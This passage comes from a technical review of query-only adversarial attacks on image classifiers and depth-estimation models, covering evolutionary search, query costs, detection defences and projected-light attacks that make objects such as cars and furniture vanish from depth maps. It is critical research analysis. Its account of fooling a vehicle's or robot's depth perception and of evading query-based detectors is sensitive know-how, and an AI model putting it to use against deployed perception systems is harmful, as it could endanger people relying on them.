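The perturbations look different from picture to picture. Those for the tiger cat and the guitar contain a few bright pixels, and the other three contain stripes. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the method adapts to each image. But they report only one result per picture, and two runs on the same picture might differ just as much.

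### Making an object vanish from a depth map

Daimo and colleagues attacked two published depth models without retraining them. Laina and colleagues had trained the indoor model on NYU Depth v2, which contains images of rooms with measured depths. Godard and colleagues had trained the outdoor model, Monodepth2, on KITTI, which contains recordings from a moving car. Monodepth2 learned by reconstructing one camera view from another, without measured depths.

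Eight of the 11 indoor scenes are computer-generated, which let Daimo and colleagues swap the furniture while keeping the viewpoint and lighting fixed. They treated each piece of furniture as a box and perturbed its visible faces.

| Scenes | Target object | Result in the depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Three rendered rooms | Tall, box-shaped furniture such as a wardrobe and a refrigerator | Object largely vanished |
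| One rendered room | Sofa | Sofa seemed to move backwards |
| One rendered room | Dining table with chairs | Object remained |
| Three rendered rooms | Two of the tall objects and the sofa, with a dining set added to the room | Depth changed as it did without the dining set |
| Two photographs of rooms | Table shelf, door | Object vanished |
| One photograph of a room | Sofa | Object remained |
| Two photographs of roads | Car | Most of the car vanished |
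| One photograph of a road | Car | Little change |

Three rooms had a dining set added as a test, but the extra objects nearby did not protect the target. These rooms reuse earlier furniture, so the 14 scenes contain only 11 different targets. Seven targets vanished completely or mostly, three resisted the attack, and the result for the rendered sofa is ambiguous. Daimo and colleagues call the sofa's movement "difficult to see at a first glance".

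Neither car disappeared completely from the depth map. The first lost its top and middle but kept a strip at the bottom about as high as the pavement. The second lost its bonnet and cabin but kept its front bumper. The experiment didn't test whether a self-driving car would still brake, which depends on how its software treats such a low obstacle.

### Why some objects resisted

Daimo and colleagues attribute the differences to shape. They conclude that tall rectangular objects are the most likely to cause errors, while thin, rod-like parts such as dining chair legs are harder to attack.

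The rendered dining table is weak evidence for this, because it differed from the other furniture in more than shape. Daimo and colleagues perturbed only the top of the table, but two faces of the tall objects and three of the sofa. They left the table's legs unperturbed, so the model could still use any information the legs provided. To separate the effect of shape from that of perturbed area, they could have perturbed an equally small area of the refrigerator. Shape also does not obviously explain the outdoor results, since all three targets were cars and only two vanished.

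Height has a geometric effect that may matter more. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above the floor, with an object 3 metres away and a wall 4.5 metres away. If the object vanished, the line of sight through a point 10 centimetres up its front would continue to the floor, about 3.2 metres from the camera. A line through any point more than 50 centimetres up would reach the wall. The correct depth would therefore change by only 0.2 metres near the floor but by 1.5 metres higher up. Averaged over the whole front, the change is about 1.3 metres for a refrigerator 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres for the front of a sofa 45 centimetres high. The search can therefore gain less by removing a low object, and a person comparing the two depth maps would see less difference. Similarly, the road just behind the foot of a car is almost as close as the car, so even a perfect attack would change little there.

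The cues that depth models use may also matter. Daimo and colleagues cite van Dijk and de Croon, who found that a model trained on driving scenes judged an object's distance by its vertical position in the picture and ignored its size. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* argues more broadly that such networks rely on learned cues such as colour, vertical position and shadows. A pattern on an object's surface can change its colour, but not where it meets the ground or the shadow it casts. This is consistent with the strips that remained of the two cars, but less so with the results for tall furniture, since a wardrobe also stands on the floor and still vanished.

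Daimo and colleagues confined the perturbation to the object, and an attack with access to gradients suggests that this makes the task harder. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) attacked several models, including a version of Monodepth2, with faint changes to the whole picture. Like Daimo and colleagues, they removed cars from the depth map, but some of the changes that did this were far from the car. They could even attack a pedestrian or a cyclist without altering any of that person's pixels. The models evidently use an object's surroundings to judge its depth.

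The third car may therefore have survived because of this restriction, the block patterns or the length of the search, so its survival is poor evidence that Monodepth2 is robust in that scene. Daimo and Ono (2023), who used a video projector, again had trouble with low objects, but Kusakabe and colleagues later made nearly all of a sofa vanish from the depth map of the same indoor model.

### How much weight the scenes can bear

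Of the 14 scenes, eight are rendered and six come from the models' own training data, so none is a real photograph that the model had not seen. The clean depth maps of those six may be unusually good, because models usually perform better on pictures they were trained on. It is hard to predict whether this makes an attack easier or harder. The indoor model learned from photographs of real rooms, so it may be less stable on the plain, artificial surfaces of rendered ones. New photographs from the same kind of camera would have avoided both problems.

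Daimo and colleagues mostly describe their results by how the depth maps look. They also define a numerical measure, the object's pseudo-volume, which is the error sum from their first objective taken only over the object's front. But they give no values for it when discussing the results, so a reader cannot tell how much further the wardrobe moved than the sofa.

The experiments also lack a control with random patterns. If random blocks of the same strength on the refrigerator had changed its estimated depth by half as much, only the other half of the change would be due to the search. Daimo and colleagues do not report repeated runs either. A second run on the third car could have shown whether the first was unlucky.

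Daimo and colleagues compare their perturbations only with the patches that Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020) designed for Monodepth2 in *Monocular Depth Estimators*. A patch replaces a small square of the picture instead of adding to it. Mathew and colleagues used gradients to train their patches on more than 45,000 KITTI frames to disrupt the network's internal features in any picture. Daimo and colleagues placed two of these patches in their three road scenes and saw no change in the depth maps, whereas their own perturbations removed most of two cars.

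Daimo and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The patches had to work on every picture, while the evolutionary search designed a new perturbation for each scene. The patches also had no particular target, so they were not designed to make a car disappear. However, Mathew and colleagues had the advantage of full access to the model.

The patches also had some effect in the tests by Mathew and colleagues, where they raised Monodepth2's root mean square error from 4.91 metres to 5.31 with the smallest patch and 6.17 with the largest, or by about 8 and 26 per cent. The error can rise this much across many pictures even if the car stays where it was in three scenes. A fairer test would have given a gradient attack the same target depth map, object surface and perturbation limit as the evolutionary search. The difference between their results would then have measured how much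 the search loses by not having access to the gradients.

### What a depth map gives the attacker

VGG16 returns at most 1,000 confidence scores per query. The indoor depth model returns a 160 by 124 map (19,840 values), and the outdoor model returns a 640 by 192 map (122,880 values).

Daimo and colleagues use little of the detail in the depth map, because they add up the errors over the pixels and pass only the sum to the algorithm. An attacker can also use the map to find where the model's errors are large, which a class label or a list of confidence scores doesn't show. *BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this in a query-only patch attack that is neither evolutionary nor multi-objective. The attack changes one small square of the patch at a time, and is more likely to pick squares where the depth error is already large. Choosing squares this way raised the error on Monodepth2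 after 300,000 queries from 38.4 to 54.9 metres without the attack's other two refinements, and from 52.3 to 60.5 metres with them.

A depth map also lets the attacker set more varied goals. An attacker who targets a classifier picks one wrong class from a list, whereas Wong and colleagues made whole scenes appear 10 per cent closer or farther away, mirrored them, and replaced a street full of vehicles with an open road. When they tried to turn outdoor scenes upside down, however, parts of the cars often stayed at the bottom of the depth map. The network had learned from road scenes that nearby things are in the lower half of the picture, and it predicted this even for upside-down photographs.

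This freedom means that the attacker has to specify the error they want. Lowering a classifier's score for "frog" far enough always produces a wrong label, because the scores add up to 1 and the other classes' total rises as the "frog" score falls. Depth values have no fixed total, and pushing a pixel away from its original depth does not push it towards any particular other depth. Wong and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted an attack on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. That attack pushes the output away from the original and pulls it towards the target. On depth models, the push made the result overshoot the target, so they kept only the pull. Daimo and colleagues also measure only the distance to the target.

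### When a depth attack counts as successful

Cheng and colleagues point out that a depth model's error grows gradually as the attack makes more queries, whereas an attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails. When they fitted a patch to a single picture, the error on Monodepth2 was 3.2 metres after 1,000 queries, 9.1 metres after 10,000 and 24.2 metres after 30,000. The success rate of an attack on a depth model therefore depends on the error threshold, as it does with word error rates.

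Researchers have measured depth error in different ways, and the choice can change the result considerably. Mathew and colleagues use two formulas to compare the estimates with laser-measured distances. The root mean square error squares each error in metres before averaging, which gives extra weight to large errors, and these tend to occur at distant points. The absolute relative error divides each error by the true distance, so an error of 2 metres counts ten times as much at 5 metres as at 50. Errors at short distances matter more for a vehicle about to hit something. A patch of 72 by 72 pixels raised the root mean square error of a model called DDVO by 26 per cent, but its absolute relative error by only 6 per cent.

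Comparing the output with true distances also mixes the attack's effect with the model's ordinary mistakes. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model's outputs for the adversarial patch and for a plain black patch in the same place. They average the difference over the patch and over 100 test scenes, so their figure measures how far the attack moved the depth estimate.

The obvious measure of a targeted attack is the remaining distance to the target, which Wong and colleagues express as a percentage of the target depth. With their largest permitted perturbation, the scenes that they wanted to shift by 10 per cent ended up within about 0.5 per cent of the target, while the upside-down outdoor scenes were still about 15 per cent away. These figures have to be compared with the distance before the attack, as did the distances of Khare and colleagues' transcripts from their target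 texts. A scene that should appear 10 per cent farther away starts only about 9 per cent from its target, so a remaining error of 15 per cent would mean that the attack had made the error larger. The same remaining error can be a real improvement for an upside-down scene, because its near and far parts have to change places.

Pseudo-volume has this problem too. Its starting value depends on how many pixels the object covers and how far it stands from the background, so a large refrigerator with half its pseudo-volume left can score worse than an untouched stool. Kusakabe and colleagues correct for this with a presence rate. For each pixel of the object, they divide the remaining difference between estimated and background depth by the difference before the attack, and then average the results:

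e = mean of |d_est − d_back| / |d_orig − d_back|

If an object is 2 metres away, in front of a wall at 3 metres, and the attack moves the object's estimated depth to 2.5 metres, e is 0.5. The value of e is 1 if the attack leaves the estimated depth unchanged and 0 if it moves it to the depth of the background.

The presence rate also has two weaknesses. If the attack moves the object's estimated depth to 4 metres, a metre behind the wall, e is again 1, although a robot would no longer see an obstacle at 2 metres. Near the floor, where the object and the background have almost the same depth, the divisor is close to zero, so a small ordinary error can dominate the average. Reporting the share of the object's pixels whose estimated depth changed by more than a fixed distance would avoid both, and reporting the closest remaining estimate would show whether any obstacle was left for a robot to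 detect.

None of these measures sets a threshold for how much of an object must disappear. Kusakabe and colleagues note that researchers often count an attack as successful when only part of the object disappears, because removing all of it is difficult. Daimo and colleagues succeeded in two of their three road scenes by that standard, but in none if the whole car must disappear.

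## Comparisons with other search methods, and the cost in queries

Ono's group used multi-objective search for its image and depth attacks but did not run a single-objective search for comparison. Evidence on whether the extra objective helps must therefore come from other studies, nearly all of them on image classifiers. A fair test would keep the classifier, images, encoding and number of queries the same and change only how the search ranks its candidates. Bartlett and colleagues at TU Delft come closest to this.

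### One encoding, five ways of ranking

The five versions of their attack share an encoding, a list of pixels with their new colours, and the same operators for adding, deleting and altering entries. They differ in which candidates survive. One version selects only on the classifier's confidence. The other four also minimise the number of changed pixels, using NSGA-II, MOEA/D, NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA. The last two are "many-objective" algorithms, designed for problems with more than two objectives, but here they optimise the same two as NSGA-II and MOEA/D.

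The researchers attacked five classifiers (two VGG and three ResNet networks) with 150 ImageNet photographs and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 37,500 runs. Each run had a population of 20 and a maximum of 600 generations, or about 12,000 queries. After finding an adversarial example, a run continued for another 20 generations, or about 400 queries, to look for a better one.

The single-objective version was the fastest and succeeded most often. MOEA/D had the same median success rate, 100 per cent, but did worse on the harder pictures. NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels. The single-objective version came second, although it ignored the number of changed pixels and the other four searches all tried to minimise it.

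The encoding and the stopping rule probably explain this. Each candidate starts with only a few changed pixels and gains a few at a time, and the run ends soon after the first success. The single-objective search therefore has little time to accumulate unnecessary changes. NSGA-II's lead might have grown if the run had continued longer after the first success.

MOEA/D, the algorithm Ono's group favours, changed by far the most pixels. This result may not apply to the group's own attacks, because Bartlett and colleagues describe a version that adds up the weighted objectives instead of using the Tchebycheff formula, and they used a much smaller population. But it does show that including perturbation size as a second objective does not guarantee a small perturbation.

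They also tried shrinking the perturbation afterwards. The procedure picks a changed pixel at random, moves its colour back towards the original in steps, and stops just before the classifier recovers the right label. If the pixel gets all the way back, it drops off the list. For one photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel, they give these figures:

| Search | Changed pixels, before | Changed pixels, after | Colour difference, before | Colour difference, after | Repetitions |
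|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective | 28 | 3 | 7,438 | 1,086 | 85 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 4,719 | 549 | 47 |
| NSGA-III | 20 | 5 | 4,875 | 1,268 | 48 |
| AGE-MOEA | 48 | 9 | 12,884 | 2,692 | 102 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 1,550,187 | 415 | 7,739 |

The clean-up nearly eliminated NSGA-II's advantage, and MOEA/D went from the largest colour difference to the smallest. (The text gives reductions of about 40 per cent, but these figures work out at 88 per cent for NSGA-II.) Each repetition takes at least one query, so for the single-objective search the clean-up probably took a few hundred queries at most, far fewer than the 12,000 allowed for the search itself. An attacker who wants a small perturbation could therefore ignore size at first and trim the result. However, this result comes from one picture, and Williams and Li argue the opposite. They cite earlier work on the difficulty of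 removing changed pixels one by one, and conclude that a search should minimise error and size together.

### Success before size

Williams and Li tested their rule of ranking success before perturbation size by running their attack a second time with ordinary Pareto dominance instead. They also adapted Sparse-RS, a random search that works on one candidate at a time, to use the rule. Each attack had a limit of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet, and they used 1,000 images for each classifier. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of changed pixels.

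| Classifier and attack | Success before size | Ordinary dominance | Random search, success before size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 91.5% (18.9) | 87.3% (20.2) | 90.1% (20.3) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 86.5% (19.0) | 9.0% (19.4) | 84.4% (21.9) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, untargeted | 84.4% (15.0) | 82.5% (19.6) | 83.5% (21.1) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, targeted | 44.2% (18.4) | 8.6% (23.5) | 44.2% (21.2) |
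| ImageNet, MobileNet, untargeted | 98.2% (113.4) | 98.2% (133.9) | 97.7% (135.1) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, untargeted | 97.6% (130.6) | 86.3% (133.8) | 96.9% (134.4) |

An adversarially trained classifier was trained on adversarial examples. The captions on two of the original tables contradict the text, apparently because someone swapped the labels. The numbers above follow the text.

Ordinary dominance did almost as well in most untargeted attacks but much worse in the targeted ones. A targeted search usually has to improve on many failed candidates before one succeeds. Under ordinary dominance, a failed candidate with a smaller perturbation can survive alongside one that is closer to the target, and may displace it when space is short. The population here had only two members, which is too few to represent a front. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary dominance suits a tiny population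 badly, but it is weaker evidence about a population of 100.

The random search, which has no population, succeeded nearly as often as the evolutionary search but changed a few more pixels. Williams and Li also found that leaving out crossover made no difference. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the ranking rule and the mutation operator, with little from the population or crossover.

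Some of the average L2 norms that the paper reports for CIFAR-10 are above 20. With at most 24 changed pixels, three channels each and no change larger than 1, the norm cannot exceed √72, or about 8.5. The reported values may be squared norms, so the paper's L2 figures need caution, but its pixel counts do not have this problem.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

The attention-guided attack of Wang and colleagues has the most striking results. It reduced the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers from 77.1 and 78.4 per cent to zero on 2,000 pictures, using a population of 50 and 200 generations, or 10,000 queries per picture. The Boundary Attack, which also relies only on queries, left an accuracy of 30 per cent after 125,000 queries, and ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, left 10 to 12 per cent after more than 220,000.

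These figures are not directly comparable across the three attacks. The Boundary Attack uses only labels, while the other two use confidence scores. It also keeps the image misclassified throughout, so an accuracy of 30 per cent makes sense only if the researchers limited the perturbation size or some runs failed to start, and they do not explain which. Its average L2 norm on the first classifier was 0.036, about a hundredth of the 3.96 for their own attack. The Boundary Attack may have failed more often because it had to produce much fainter perturbations.

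In a separate test on 30 pictures, Wang and colleagues compared their attack with the block method of Suzuki and colleagues. The block method failed to fool one network on two pictures and the other on five, while the new attack fooled both networks on every picture. The two attacks differ in the search algorithm, the encoding, the region they may change and the starting population. Wang and colleagues examined some of these differences separately, but only on one or two pictures at a time. For example, when they ran NSGA-II on their own formulation, it fooled both classifiers but needed larger perturbations than their own algorithm, which is designed for problems with many variables. None of these tests includes a single-objective search, so they show which multi-objective design works better on large pictures, but not whether the second objective helped.

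### How much single-objective searches differ

A multi-objective attack can also look good because it was compared with a weak method. Qiu and colleagues compared three single-objective evolution strategies, using the same encoding and a limit of 10,000 queries for each. The simplest, (1+1)-ES, keeps one candidate and replaces it when a mutated copy does better. NES estimates a promising direction from random trials. CMA-ES, here with a population of 25, also learns how changes in different variables should be combined. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, (1+1)-ES succeeded for 6.2 per cent of the images, NES for 4.2 per cent and CMA-ES for 77.1 per cent. The choice of single-objective algorithm thus made a larger difference than the number of objectives did in the Delft study.

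The gap was smaller in untargeted attacks, where the limit on how far each colour value could change mattered a great deal:

| Largest change per value | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES | Mean queries, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% | 3,219 |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% | 701 |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% | 294 |
| 0.07 | 86.4% | 96.6% | 100% | 125 |
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% | 60 |

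At the three looser limits, the median number of queries was about 20 or lower for every algorithm. As Qiu and colleagues also observe, random noise or something close to it was enough for more than half of the pictures, and the search had hardly begun. Success rates on easy settings are therefore weak evidence of which search is better.

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven other single-objective optimisers: a genetic algorithm, four kinds of differential evolution and two newer methods, GWO and INFO. Their population of 500 and limit of 500 iterations allow 250,000 queries per run. On ImageNet with a limit of 0.01, none of the seven succeeded on any picture, although CMA-ES had a success rate of 83.5 per cent at nominally the same limit with at most 10,000 queries.

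The two studies attacked different networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but their different encodings are a more likely reason for such a gap. Qiu and colleagues searched for a small pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it, which leaves 3,072 variables and makes neighbouring pixels change together. Zarzecki and Arabas treated all 150,528 values as separate variables. Someone who ran only their seven optimisers might have concluded that the network was robust at this limit. *An efficient general black-box adversarial attack approach based on multi-objective optimization* (2021) warns that inefficient queries can give this false sense of robustness, and proposes changing pixels in blocks.

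The rankings also depend on when the comparison stops. In *EvolBA*, Tajima and Ono attacked four classifiers with 50 pictures, using only the predicted labels. They compared their evolution strategy with the Boundary Attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses random trials to estimate the direction of the boundary between right and wrong answers. All three methods start from a misclassified picture, so the paper compares them by the average L2 norm of the perturbation that remains.

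| Classifier | *EvolBA*, 2,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 2,000 | Boundary Attack, 2,000 | *EvolBA*, 30,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 30,000 | Boundary Attack, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 20.30 | 16.11 | 75.81 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.88 | 19.21 | 65.50 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.54 | 50.32 | 75.70 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| ViT | 28.98 | 21.35 | 72.22 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

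HopSkipJump was ahead on three classifiers after 2,000 queries, but on only one after 30,000. Starting the evolution strategy from an image with fractal-like detail instead of random noise reduced its norms at 2,000 queries to between 12 and 20, but made little difference by the end. An attacker limited to few queries and a tester who can make many could reasonably choose different methods.

The ranking of methods can also reverse as attacks get harder. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) studies a method in which all candidates drift towards a weighted average of the population while random noise keeps them exploring. The method beat NES and other comparable methods in easier settings, such as untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but performed worst of all in targeted attacks.

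### The case for a front and the case for one objective

The usual argument for a front is that nobody has to choose a weight between error and size. The benchmark by Zarzecki and Arabas shows how much that choice can matter. Their objective subtracts the squared perturbation norm, multiplied by a weight, from a measure of the classifier's error. These are success rates on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.1:

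| Optimiser | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61.0% | 81.8% | 52.0% | 33.8% |
| Differential evolution | 59.7% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| SHADE (self-adjusting differential evolution) | 40.3% | 57.1% | 39.0% | 37.7% |
| GWO | 32.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |

The genetic algorithm does nearly twice as well as GWO with a weight of 0.1, but about half as well with a weight of 100. If a tester fixes one weight in advance, that choice determines which method does better.

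The results appear to rest on only 77 CIFAR-10 pictures and 20 ImageNet pictures, with one result each, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/77 and 1/20 respectively. The paper, however, mentions 100 runs per picture. In the CIFAR-10 runs with a weight of zero, every success came at "1.0" in a column that supposedly counts queries but more likely counts iterations of 500 candidates. If so, whenever the random starting population failed, the 499 further iterations never produced a success. A working search is unlikely to behave this way, so these runs don't reliably show that a size penalty improves success. The differences between the four weights in the table don't depend on these runs.

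For a tester, the more important advantage of a front is that it shows the whole trade-off. Suppose classifier A first fails at a perturbation size of 3 and gives a confident wrong answer at 4, while classifier B first fails at 2 but gives a confident wrong answer only at 9. Which is more robust depends on which kind of failure matters and how large a perturbation the tester considers realistic. A search for one adversarial example of size 5 or less would succeed against both classifiers without showing this difference.

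A tester can also see a trade-off by repeating a single-objective search under several perturbation limits, as Qiu and colleagues in effect did with five limits for ResNet-50. Their mean query counts for CMA-ES add up to about 4,400 per picture, less than half of what Wang and colleagues used for one multi-objective run. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the studies limit perturbations differently and CMA-ES stops at its first success. Still, producing a front does not necessarily take fewer queries than repeating a single-objective search.

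An attacker has less use for a Pareto front, because one adversarial example is enough. Queries spent improving faint perturbations that do not fool the model are wasted. The Delft results fit this argument, since the single-objective search was both the fastest and the most successful. The ranking rule of Williams and Li also fits, since it ranks candidates by one goal at a time, even though they call their attack multi-objective.

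Keeping the objectives separate therefore seems to help testers who want to see a trade-off more than attackers who want a successful attack. For speech and depth models, this is an extrapolation, because none of the digital studies on them compares multi-objective and single-objective searches with the same encoding and budget. Kusakabe and colleagues compared MOEA/D with an evolution strategy in a physical setting, but they also changed the encoding.

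### Counting the queries

Few of the multi-objective studies report how many queries they used, but the population size times the number of generations gives an upper bound per input, not counting the starting population.

| Study | Calculation | Ceiling | Estimate with a fifth renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khare and colleagues (speech) | 100 × 50 | 5,000 | |
| Wang and colleagues (images) | 50 × 200 | 10,000 | |
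| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues (speech) | 100 × 100 | 10,000 | |
| Bartlett and colleagues (images) | 20 × 600 | 12,000 | |
| Suzuki and colleagues (CIFAR-10 frog) | 500 × 1,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Daimo and colleagues (depth) | 100 × 5,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Ishida and Ono (spoken commands) | 100 × 2,000 × 9 lags | 1,800,000 | 360,000 |

The last column accounts for Suzuki and colleagues' version of MOEA/D, which works on only a fifth of the population in each generation. If Ishida and Ono, and Daimo and colleagues, used the same version, their totals would shrink in the same proportion. Neither paper confirms that they did, so these figures are estimates.

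Even the lower figures for Ono's group are well above those of the other studies. Part of the difference comes from the task, because Ishida and Ono test every candidate at nine lags. In the run they plot, confidence began to fall below 0.5 after 250 generations, which took up to 225,000 queries, or about 45,000 on the lower estimate.

The maximum number of queries the researchers allowed can be far more than the attack needed. Daimo and colleagues might have made a refrigerator vanish after 20,000 queries and used the rest for small improvements. To find out, they would have to plot the remaining depth error against the number of queries, as Tajima and Ono do for the perturbation size. The curve would also show whether the objects that the attack failed to remove were still changing when the search ended.

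### Price, rate limits and detection

These totals are modest for developers who run the model on their own hardware. A computer that processes 100 inputs per second needs less than an hour and a half for 500,000 inputs and five hours for 1.8 million.

An outsider who attacks a commercial service has to pay for each query and wait for its answer. At a hypothetical price of $1 per 1,000 queries, 10,000 queries cost $10, 500,000 cost $500, and 1.8 million cost $1,800. At one query per second, they take just under three hours, nearly six days and about three weeks, respectively. The price alone would not deter an attacker with one valuable target, but most of these attacks produce a perturbation for a single input, so attacking ten images costs ten times as much. A daily query limit is a stronger obstacle. At 1,000 queries a day, a search that needs 500,000 would take 500 days.

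Rate limits do much less against efficient attacks. Williams and Li needed at most 1,000 queries per attack on small pictures, and CMA-ES fooled more than half of the ImageNet pictures within a few dozen queries at the looser perturbation limits. A rate limit strict enough to stop these attacks would also block many ordinary customers.

A provider can also look for signs of a search. Every candidate in an evolutionary attack is a slightly altered copy of the same input, so the service receives thousands of near-duplicates. Stateful defences keep a compact record of recent inputs and reject new ones that resemble too many of them. Bartlett and colleagues say a drawback of attacks that need many queries is that they are more likely to be detected.

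Such detectors can work well against attacks that ignore them, but much less well against attackers who adapt. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, modified six common query-only attacks to account for the detector. This raised the attacks' success rates against recent stateful defences from almost zero to almost 100 per cent on several datasets. They did not separately examine multi-objective evolutionary attacks, whose large populations might make adaptation harder or easier. It would still be risky for a provider to rely on a detector that has not been tested against an adaptive attacker.

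Another defence, called RND, disrupts the search instead of detecting it. It adds random noise to each query, so the attacker can no longer tell whether a small improvement is real. When Williams and Li tested RND against their attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell only from 91.5 to 85.4 per cent in untargeted attacks and from 86.5 to 83.3 per cent in targeted ones. On two ImageNet classifiers, the success rate stayed within half a percentage point, but the reported perturbation norm more than doubled, an effect that the success rate alone doesn't show. The noise apparently hid the small gains that the search needs to reduce a perturbation, while large changes to a few pixels still fooled the classifiers.

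Detecting an attack from its queries is also harder for some perception models than for others. Customers of a photo-labelling service seldom submit the same picture a thousand times, so near-duplicates are suspicious, but a depth model on a robot or in a car normally receives dozens of almost identical frames every second. The depth model also usually runs on the device, so an attacker who buys the device can query the model without a provider counting the requests.

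## Tests with projected light on real objects

The digital attack of Daimo and colleagues adds its perturbation after the picture is taken, so an attacker targeting a robot would have to alter the picture between the camera and the depth model. Ono's group has since tried to produce the same effect by shining patterned light from a video projector onto the object, so that the camera records the perturbation along with the scene. The attacker then doesn't have to break into the robot's software, but the search still needs the depth maps that the model returns.

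### Patterns designed in simulation

Daimo and Ono (2023), in *Projection-Based Physical Adversarial Attack for Monocular Depth Estimation*, designed light patterns in a computer-graphics simulation, then projected them in a real scene. To limit computation, they used a multi-fidelity scheme, which combines quick, rough evaluations with slow, accurate ones. In both the simulated and real scenes, the depth model overestimated the distance to the lit objects.

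The effect was weaker on real objects than in simulation, but the group's later papers do not quantify the gap. Kusakabe, Mukaida and Ono (2024), in *Optical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimators Using Physics-in-the-loop Optimization*, write that the projected patterns did not match the simulated results. Kusakabe and colleagues (2025) attribute the shortfall to reflectance, ambient light and camera noise, which are hard to simulate.

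Reflectance alone can cause a large error in the simulation. A white surface might reflect 80 per cent of incoming light and a dark one 10 per cent, so the same beam brightens the white surface eight times as much. If the simulation uses the wrong reflectance, the camera records a different pattern from the one the search produced.

The search tends to widen the gap between simulated and real results. It tries many patterns and keeps the one that scores best in the simulation, but some patterns score well only because of the simulation's errors. The chosen pattern is therefore likely to do worse in a real room than predicted, even if the simulation is accurate for most patterns.

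### Moving the search into the room

Kusakabe, Kawano and colleagues (2023), in *A Preliminary Study on Adversarial Attack to Monocular Depth Estimator*, made real projections part of the search. The early generations use a cheap approximation of the photograph that the camera would take:

F(χ) = I + (a · Hχ + b)

Here I is a photograph of the object without the pattern, χ is the pattern, H fits the pattern to the object's surface in the photograph, and a and b correct the pattern's colour. In the later generations, the projector shows each candidate on the object and the camera photographs the result. If a and b are the same for the whole surface, the formula omits differences in reflectance between its light and dark parts, but the photographs of real projections include them.

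The search minimised the group's usual two objectives, depth error and the L2 norm of the perturbation. Kusakabe and colleagues tested it on one object in a 1:12 scale model of a room. The part of the object left of centre seemed to move back.

In 2024, Kusakabe and colleagues dropped the approximation and evaluated every candidate by real projection, an approach they call physics-in-the-loop optimisation. They ran MOEA/D with the same two objectives, a population of 40 and 700 generations, or at most 28,000 projections. The search improved the front on both objectives. They show the depth map for only one candidate, in which a locker appears farther back and its top merges with the wall. They planned to improve the search algorithm and try other depth models.

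### Four experiments in a model room

In their 2025 paper, Kusakabe and colleagues again used a 1:12 model room and real projections, but replaced MOEA/D with sep-CMA-ES and made depth error the only objective. They took the target depth map from the scene without the object. Their presence rate is 1 if the object is fully present in the depth map and 0 if it has vanished.

| Experiment | Depth model | Object | Candidates × generations | Projections per search | Result |
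|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOEA/D against sep-CMA-ES | Laina and colleagues | Locker | 28 × 900 | Up to 25,200 | Locker disappeared further with sep-CMA-ES |
| Simulated against real evaluation | Laina and colleagues | Locker | 31 × 800 | 24,800 | Simulated pattern lost much of its effect in the real room |
| Low objects | Laina and colleagues | Gas stove, sofa | 30 × 800 | 24,000 | Left half of the stove and nearly all of the sofa vanished |
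| Newer depth model | Depth Anything v2 small | Locker | 32 × 1,700 | 54,400 | Presence rate of 0.312 |

The second experiment shows the gap between simulation and reality most clearly. In the simulation, one pattern made the right half of the locker vanish. When Kusakabe and colleagues projected the same pattern onto the real locker, the depth errors were less severe. The pattern and the depth model were the same in both cases, so the likely cause is the difference between the simulated and real scenes.

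The search with real projections found a pattern that affected the real locker about as much as the simulated pattern had affected the simulated one. This suggests that evaluating candidates with real projections closes most of the gap between simulated and real results, although the evidence is a visual comparison on one object. The paper does not state whether the simulated search used sep-CMA-ES, so a change of algorithm may account for part of the improvement.

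Evaluating patterns on a real object is slow. If projecting a pattern, photographing it and estimating the depth took one second, each search in the first three experiments would last about seven hours and the one in the fourth about 15. The camera, object and lighting have to stay the same throughout, or early and late candidates are not comparable. A tester can arrange this in a laboratory, but an attacker would need the scene, or a good copy of it, for just as long, as well as a depth map of the scene without the object. Kusakabe and colleagues consider projection especially alarming because it requires no contact with the object, but this applies more to the finished attack than to the search for it.

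Camera noise makes the final score slightly too favourable, because the algorithm returns the pattern with the lowest measured error, and a low measurement can be partly due to noise in the photograph. Projecting and photographing the final pattern several more times would give a fairer estimate, but Kusakabe and colleagues do not report doing so.

### Why the single-objective search did better

In the first experiment, sep-CMA-ES and MOEA/D attacked the same depth model with real projections. The sep-CMA-ES pattern blurred the boundary around the upper part of the locker more than the MOEA/D pattern did, and it gave a lower presence rate.

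Instead of combining existing candidates, sep-CMA-ES draws new ones from a normal distribution:

δ = m + σ · y, where y ~ N(0, C)

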